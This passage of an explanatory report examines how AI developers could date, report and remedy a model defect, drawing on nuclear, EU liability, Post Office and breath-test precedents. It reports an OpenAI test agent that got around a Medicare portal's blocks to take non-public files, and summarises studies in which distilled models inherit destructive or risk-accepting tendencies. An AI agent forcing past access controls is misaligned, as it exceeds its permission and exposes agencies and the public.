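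The five-day deadline is short because the first report doesn't have to be complete. The maker sends any missing information when it becomes available. It has up to 60 days after filing to notify owners, and if no repair is ready by then, it writes to them again later.

### The three-year limit for nuclear plants

Operators of American nuclear plants have 60 days from discovery to report an event to the NRC, but they need not report one that ended more than three years before they discovered it. An operator that finds in 2026 that a pump was out of service for two months in 2021 does not have to report it under this rule. If the pump had been broken from 2021 until the day of discovery, the operator would have to report it, because the fault existed within the last three years. The earthquake supports in the NRC's guidelines, missing since the plant was built, are an example of such a lasting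 fault.

The limit means operators do not have to report old events that may have little to do with how a plant runs now. It applies only to reporting, so operators still have to repair any fault that remains, whatever its age.

The case for a limit of this kind is weaker in AI. Most models stay in service for much less than three years, so the limit would seldom shorten a report. When it did, it would leave out people who had used the oldest versions, some of whom may still be acting on the output. Someone who wrote down an unsafe dose from a model four years ago still needs to know that it was wrong, even if a regulator that wants reports mainly for learning might reasonably lose interest in a model retired that long ago.

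### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI's notice to the Australian government shows how much delay a reporting deadline can prevent. In June 2026, an agent in an internal OpenAI test was researching spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It got around the portal's blocks and retrieved public and non-public files.

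Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a mailbox where the public can report security problems |
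| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline at 6 pm |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent gained access. By Australian dates, the delay was 83 days. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and another 29 before it emailed the agency. The portal stayed online for five more days after the email.

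A deadline that runs from awareness could have shortened only the 29 days between awareness and the email. Under the EU Code, OpenAI would have had to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, by 17 August, 24 days before the email. It is debatable whether this breach was serious, since the Australian government rated its impact as low and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The 54 days before August depended on how well OpenAI monitored its agents, and a reporting deadline would not have shortened them. If anything, such a deadline gives more time to a company that monitors its agents less closely.

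OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. The mailbox probably mattered less, because staff found the email after a day and a half, although a call to a senior official might have shortened the delay that followed.

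On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports, none of which concerned Medicare. As Tom's Hardware explains, the framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication in such cases makes sense, because announcing a vulnerability before the system's owner fixes it helps other attackers. But this is no reason to delay a private warning to the owner, who alone can fix it.

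The case involves more than one start date. The agent got in on 19 June, but the security hole it used must have already existed. The portal was an old system, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer platform. Services Australia needed to know how long the hole had existed, because other people could have used it. OpenAI needed to know when its agents had begun to force their way past blocks. An email giving the date of a single intrusion would not have answered either question.

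Late notice can also make such questions harder to answer. Staff at Services Australia went through their logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. If the portal had kept its logs for 60 days, the entries for 19 June would still have been there on 12 August but gone by the time the email arrived.

The breach gave the government another argument for dedicated AI safety legislation, which it plans to introduce in 2027.

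### An early notice or a firm one

OpenAI's explanation for waiting has some merit, because a developer that waits a month can re-test its old versions and send one accurate notice. If it reports on the first day, it may name the wrong version, the wrong dates or even another developer's model. Correcting the report takes time, and people who have received two conflicting notices may not trust a third.

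But most of the rules in the table accept an incomplete first report. Article 73 explicitly allows one, the Code allows approximate dates, the GDPR lets a company supply information in phases, and carmakers can add to their reports as they learn more. Regulators of very different products have concluded that an early, rough report is useful. They can also understand that a provisional window may change. A developer could report that the defect began no later than 16 August and may go back to 1 July or earlier, and say that it will finish testing the older versions by the end of October.

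Users are a harder case, since a notice asks them to worry about something that may not apply to them. In the invented service, people ask the question that exposes the defect about 33 times a day, and the model gets it wrong about three times in ten. How many warnings would be correct depends on how the developer chooses whom to warn. If only version C has the defect, the figures up to the day of discovery are:

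| People warned | Number of warnings | Share who received an unsafe dose |
|---|---|---|
| Those who asked the failing question since 1 July | 3,000 | 30% |
| Those who asked it since 1 January | 9,000 | 10% |
| Everyone who asked about any medicine since 1 July, at 10,000 a day | 910,000 | 0.1% |

The number of warnings depends less on the length of the window than on the choice of people to warn. Tripling the window triples the number of warnings, while failing to identify the question on which the model fails multiplies it by about 300. A developer worried about sending too many warnings should therefore work on identifying that question before considering a shorter window.

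Waiting for a firm date can also harm people. Suppose re-testing versions A and B takes four weeks, and that each week 1 in 100 of the people who received an unsafe dose from C acts on it. About 36 of the 910 would do so before the developer had a date. Warning everyone who has used the model since January on the first day would protect them, but it could also alarm 6,000 people who had used versions without the defect. The developer can avoid most of both problems by warning C's users at once and holding back the other notices until it has tested A and B. If a quick trial of version A produces an unsafe dose on the first afternoon, the developer should warn A's users that day too.

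Too many notices also burden the organisations that receive them. The Australian mailbox attracted hoaxes, and staff looked at it once a day. Longpre and colleagues note that some flaws affect many companies' models, but recipients of a report do not pass it on by default, so an outside researcher has to send a separate form to each company. A developer that finds such a flaw in its own model has the same difficulty if it wants to warn its competitors. The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed range from 7 fields to 53. Longer forms help recipients sort reports but make people less likely to send them.

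Regulators have tried to reduce the reporting burden. The NRC presumes that a fault found in a routine test began on the day of the test, which keeps minor faults out of the reports it receives, and the EU Code lets developers combine similar incidents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach to the authorities, and requiring reports only for breaches likely to pose a high risk. None of these measures requires a company to settle every date before it reports.

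A provisional notice is useful only if the developer corrects it, and the urgency of the correction depends on whether the start date moves earlier or later. If re-testing shows that version B also has the defect, the start date moves from 1 July to 1 April, and about 910 more people need a warning immediately. If complete logs show that the defect began on 14 August, the developer has warned people whose July answers were fine. It should tell them that too, because some may have stopped taking a medicine they need.

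## Repair, re-checking past outputs and compensation

A user who receives a warning may already have acted on an unsafe answer, and the model may still be giving unsafe answers to others. The developer has to stop these answers and remedy past ones where it can. To do both, it needs to know when the exposure window closes.

### When a repair ends the window

The window closes only after the patched model has passed a test that could detect the defect and the old version is out of use. The NRC also requires such a test to pass before it stops counting repair time.

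Confirming a repair can take hundreds of times as many trials as demonstrating the defect. In the invented service, version C gives an unsafe dose three times in ten on one kind of question. If the patched model answers that question safely ten times in a row, the patch has almost certainly changed something, because an unrepaired model would do this only 3% of the time. But a patch that merely cut the failure rate to 1 in 50 would still pass ten trials 82% of the time. With 33 such questions a day, the model would then give about two unsafe answers every three days. Showing that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, or one unsafe answer a month, takes 3,000 safe answers in a row.

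The trials should include wordings that the engineers did not use when they made the patch, since a filter that matches one phrase will pass any test containing that phrase. They should also run on the live service, because a patch that works in the laboratory may not have reached every server. If the developer goes back to version B instead, it should run the same trials on B.

### Copies that stay in use

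Some customers lock in a dated version so that their own products behave predictably. If 2% of the conversations come from customers who stay on version C until 31 December, those customers' users will receive about 16 more unsafe doses after the repair on 10 October. The window closes on 31 December for those users and on 10 October for most others, and the developer should publish both dates. The developer could shorten the longer window by putting a new filter in front of C, although these customers may object because they chose a fixed version.

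Downloaded weights are harder to fix because the developer can't replace copies on other people's computers. It can withdraw the defective file, publish a corrected one and list the checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) of defective files so that people can check which version they have. But it usually can't tell how many people still run the defective version. The developer can give a closing date for its own service, but should describe the window for downloaded copies as open.

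### Models trained on the defective model's answers

Developers often train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. The student can learn a wrong dose directly from answers that state it. If a company collected 500,000 of version C's ordinary answers, about five would contain an unsafe dose, compared with about 500 if all the answers were about medicines.

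Removing those answers may not be enough when the defect is a general tendency. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a small open model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right action, until it deleted things too readily. This model then worked through 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories. The researchers discarded every record that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe" or named a destructive tool. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining 64 to 245 records in each of three runs.

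On 100 tasks where deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulation where actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original model's.

The size of the effect is uncertain, since the three runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. Some of the increase in the first test came from distillation in general, because students of a teacher without the bias also became more destructive. That general effect disappeared in the simulation, where the agents could investigate before acting, but the effect of the biased teacher remained.

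The training method may also matter. Dang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied how a preference for cats or eagles passes from one model to a second, the student, through lists of numbers. The transfer disappeared when the whole student was trained, and generally weakened or disappeared when the student was run with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

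But the transfer does not always need closely related models. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, made two versions of a teacher, one more willing to accept a risk of harm to people and one less so. Students learned only from the teachers' correct answers to ordinary science and knowledge questions. Granite, a student from a different model family, avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other. With a second pair of teachers, Granite showed little difference. Further training towards safer choices raised the students' scores but did not remove the gap.

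Training on a defective model's answers is therefore a good reason to test a student, even after filtering and safety training, but it doesn't prove that the student has the defect. A defective student has its own window. If a company trained one on version C's answers in September and released it on 1 November, the student's window would open three weeks after C's closed. C's developer may not know that the student exists, so it should publish a test for the defect that other companies can run.

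### Which past answers to check first

In the invented service, about 3,000 people asked the failing question between 1 July and 30 September, and about 910 received an unsafe dose. At two minutes a conversation, a pharmacist would need 100 hours to read them all, so the order matters. A developer could rank each group by multiplying the chance that an answer was unsafe, the harm it would do if followed, and the chance that a warning would still help. The figures here are invented:

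| Conversation | Chance of an unsafe answer | Harm, out of 100 | Chance that a warning helps | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's dose, last week, version C | 30% | 100 | 50% | 15 |
| Adult's daily medicine, since July, version C | 30% | 40 | 80% | 9.6 |
| Adult's single dose, July, version C | 30% | 40 | 2% | 0.24 |
| Child's dose, January, version A | 5% | 100 | 2% | 0.1 |

The figures are rough, but the order is fairly robust. The July single doses would move ahead of the daily medicines only if their estimated priority were 40 times too low. Working backwards from the most recent conversation would be simpler, but some people who have been taking a wrong daily dose since July would not be reached until near the end. Answers that somebody passed on to others should also be checked early, because a pharmacy that copied an unsafe dose into a leaflet may have exposed more people than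 the model did directly.

The reviewers should read the stored answer. Asking the model the question again would show what it tends to say, but the person may have received one of the safe answers, which made up seven in ten. A program can pick out the dose and compare it with a reference table, which is safer than leaving the judgement to a language model. A grader that catches 77% of bad answers, like the one in Kaplan's experiments, would miss about 210 of the 910.

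### When the logs are gone or a customer has them

If the developer kept its logs for only 45 days, it can't read conversations from before 16 August. About 1,500 people asked the failing question between 1 July and 15 August, and about 460 of them got an answer with an unsafe dose. The developer may still have account or payment records that show who used the service in those weeks, in which case it can write to all of those users. The message should name the medicine and give the dates, the kind of question and the correct dose, so that readers can check the answer they remember or saved. Most recipients will never have asked about the medicine, but the developer can't tell which ones did, so the alternative is to warn nobody from those weeks.

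Sometimes only a customer still has the model's past answers. Suppose a pharmacy chain built an app on version C under a contract that forbids the developer from storing conversations. Only the chain can find the unsafe answers and call the patients, but it doesn't know what to look for. The developer should send it the affected model identifiers and dates, the pattern of questions that produced unsafe answers, and a program that searches for them. If the developer said only that "some medical answers may have been inaccurate", the chain would have to repeat months of investigation.

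The chain may prefer not to check its past records because it fears claims against it. The developer can ask how many records the chain has checked and how many people it has contacted, but the chain may not answer unless its contract requires it to. A regulator with power over the chain is better placed to demand these figures.

### Corrective action under the AI Act

European law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to pass some of this information on. *Article 20* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider that has reason to consider that its system breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, importers, its authorised representative and the deployers (the organisations using the system). If the system presents a risk as the Act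 defines it, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the market surveillance authorities.

These duties apply whether or not harm has occurred, unlike the duty to report incidents under Article 73. If a provider finds that its hiring software breaks the Act's accuracy requirements, it must act even if nobody can yet name an applicant who missed out on a job because of it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as do those in Article 73.

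Article 20 does not require anyone to re-check past outputs. The hiring software's provider could comply by correcting the system and notifying the employers that use it, even if the applicants whom the system had wrongly rejected heard nothing. The employers would have the old applications and would have to decide for themselves whether to reopen them. The article also covers only high-risk systems, and the invented general chat service is probably not one.

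### Liability for a product that keeps changing

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless. The Directive counts software as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, its introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

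The Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original wording, "after 9 December 2026". The old directive covers products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December". Versions A, B and C in the invented example all came out earlier in 2026, so the old directive would apply to them. To show how the new directive works, we will suppose that everything in the example happened a year later.

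Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. The Directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for professional purposes. Someone who received an unsafe dose but never took it would have no claim, and neither would a company that spent a month redoing work.

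A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including any ability of the product to keep learning after release and the moment at which its safety should be judged. That moment is normally when the product went on the market, but if the maker kept control afterwards, it is when the product left that control. Under the Directive, control includes the ability to supply software updates. A developer that runs its own chat service has this ability until it retires the model, so it can't defend an unsafe answer in September just by showing that the model was sound in July.

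The Directive does contain a defence based on the start date. A maker is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, or that it arose later. But this defence has exceptions for defects due to any of the following within the maker's control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one or more of its functions
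- software, including updates and upgrades
- a missing update that was necessary for safety
- a substantial modification of the product.

Suppose version C was sound on 1 July 2027 and a change to its search tool on 14 August made it give unsafe doses. The developer could prove that the defect started on 14 August. This later start date would shorten the list of people who could have received an unsafe dose, but the developer would still be liable for those still on it because it controlled the search tool.

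The defence is more useful to a developer whose weights other people download. If a hospital installs sound weights and adds a faulty system prompt, the developer can argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. A company that substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and then markets the result counts as a manufacturer itself. Responsibility is less clear when the developer publishes a corrected file and the hospital doesn't install it. The developer could supply an update, which suggests control, but it couldn't make the hospital install it.

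Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, including any period when the maker still controlled the product. The standard is objective, so a developer could not rely on its model having passed 200 test prompts if 300 targeted ones would probably have exposed the defect. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

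The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard for someone with one saved conversation. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. This duty doesn't cover lost logs, so the claimant may then need another presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

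A claimant has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. A man who fell ill in August 2027 and learned all of this on 1 March 2028 would have until 1 March 2031. The outer limit is ten years from the day the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. For version C, these outer limits would run out in July 2037 and July 2052.

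Those outer limits depend on what counts as the product. If C were a minor update to a service launched in January, the ten years would probably run from January, since the Directive restarts the period only after a substantial modification. A version history may therefore affect whether a claim is still possible, even if nobody disputes that the answer was unsafe.

### The Post Office convictions

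Deciding claims individually works badly when thousands of people depend on missing or unreliable records. In two cases, neither involving AI, authorities responded by setting the same time window for everyone.

The first involved Horizon, the accounting software in British post offices. Many sub-postmasters, who run local branches, were convicted of theft and fraud because of faulty Horizon data. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* quashed such convictions "on a blanket basis" when it took effect on 24 May 2024. The UK government (2024) announced that hundreds were quashed that day.

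The Act covers alleged offences between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018. The official explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, explain that this period starts when the pilot version of Horizon began to reach branches and ends when the rollout of the current version finished. It ends there because the High Court had found the current version "relatively robust" and the government knew of no relevant prosecution that involved it.

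Parliament thus dated the problem by software version rather than from the first proven error, and nobody had to show that a particular fault had caused the shortfall in their accounts. But Horizon had to be in use in the branch during at least part of the alleged offence, so a branch that received the software in 2000 was not covered back to 1996. A developer could similarly set outer dates for a defect and then check which version each customer was using.

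The Act left out offences unrelated to post office business and cases brought by prosecutors it did not list. Scotland had separate legislation. The most debatable exclusion covered people whom the Court of Appeal had refused permission to appeal or whose appeals it had dismissed. Their convictions stood, although a further appeal remained possible. People who had abandoned an appeal were cleared automatically. The rule protected the independence of the courts, but it left some of the people who had fought their convictions hardest worse off than people who had given up.

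The Act also provides a model for finding people when records are incomplete. The authorities must take all reasonable steps to identify the convictions, and must consider evidence from anyone they missed. The notes suggest searching police, court, prosecution and Post Office employment records. A developer without logs could likewise search several kinds of record and let people it missed come forward.

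### The Massachusetts breath tests

The second case concerned the Alcotest 9510, a machine that police in Massachusetts used to test drivers' breath for alcohol. The Office of Alcohol Testing, part of the state police laboratory, certified each machine every year. As the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounted in *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023), the window changed several times as judges learned more:

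| Stage | Window | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling of February 2017 | June 2011 to 14 September 2014 | The office had no written procedure for certifying machines |
| State's proposal after the discovery of withheld records | Extended to 31 August 2017 | Defendants had by then received the records |
| Defendants' proposal | Extended until the office was accredited | Outside assessors would have checked its work |
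| Final order of July 2019 | Extended to 18 April 2019 | The office had met seven conditions |

The start date was the month the machines came into use, which the first ruling mistakenly gave as June 2012 before the judge corrected it. The end date moved because the office had withheld 432 worksheets on which machines had failed certification. The judge therefore wanted evidence that the office had become open as well as competent, and his conditions included staff training, published rules on disclosing evidence and a promising application for accreditation. The Massachusetts District Court's *Memorandum of Decision on Commonwealth's Motion to Admit Breath Tests Results* (2019) found that the office met the last condition on 18 April, when it posted information about the accreditation requirements online.

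He also tied the end date to when the office certified a machine rather than, as the state had wanted, to when a driver took the test. Under his rule, a machine certified on 17 April 2019 could keep producing excluded results until its next certification, perhaps a year later. The same reasoning applies to a customer who stays on version C after the developer repairs the main service.

Official documents described this rule inconsistently. The Massachusetts Trial Court's *Information Concerning the Breathalyzer Test Used in Your Court Case*, a notice to people with convictions, referred to tests administered up to 18 April 2019. The first text of the 2023 ruling did too, but the wording that the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2024) quotes from it refers to machines last certified before that date. A driver tested in May 2019 on a machine last certified before 18 April could read the notice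 and wrongly conclude that they were not covered. An AI developer should tell users which model versions were affected, as well as the dates.

The 2023 ruling concerned about 27,000 defendants. Those who asked to withdraw a guilty plea no longer had to prove serious government misconduct in their own case, but they still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct. This requirement left some people without a remedy. In a case before the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025), a man who had crashed into a house and admitted drinking argued that his conviction should be overturned automatically. The court replied that it could not overrule the higher court and that the other evidence against him was overwhelming.

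Silvia (2023) notes in *Breath Test Litigation Update* that the ruling does not address the older Alcotest 7110, which the courts had separately found reliable. Silvia thinks it unlikely, though, that the office's problems began only in 2011. The ruling also leaves open how the presumption applies to the most serious offences, such as killing someone while driving drunk. An earlier settlement had let prosecutors in those cases try to prove that a particular machine was reliable.

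### A common window for lost conversations

If the logs no longer exist, a developer or a court could use a similar presumption for the 1,500 people who asked the invented service the failing question between 1 July and 15 August. Almost nobody could claim if each person had to prove what the model answered, but presuming that everyone got an answer with an unsafe dose would be wrong for about 70% of them.

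That error would matter little if a claimant also had to show an injury typical of an overdose. Suppose such an injury affects 1 in 100 people who received an unsafe dose and 1 in 10,000 of the others. There would be about five correct claims and about a one in ten chance of any mistaken one. If the developer instead paid everyone who had asked, injured or not, about 1,040 of the 1,500 payments would go to people who had received a safe answer. Requiring a typical injury is comparable to a rule in the Directive, under which the court presumes that a product's defect caused any damage typical of it once a claimant has established that the product is defective.
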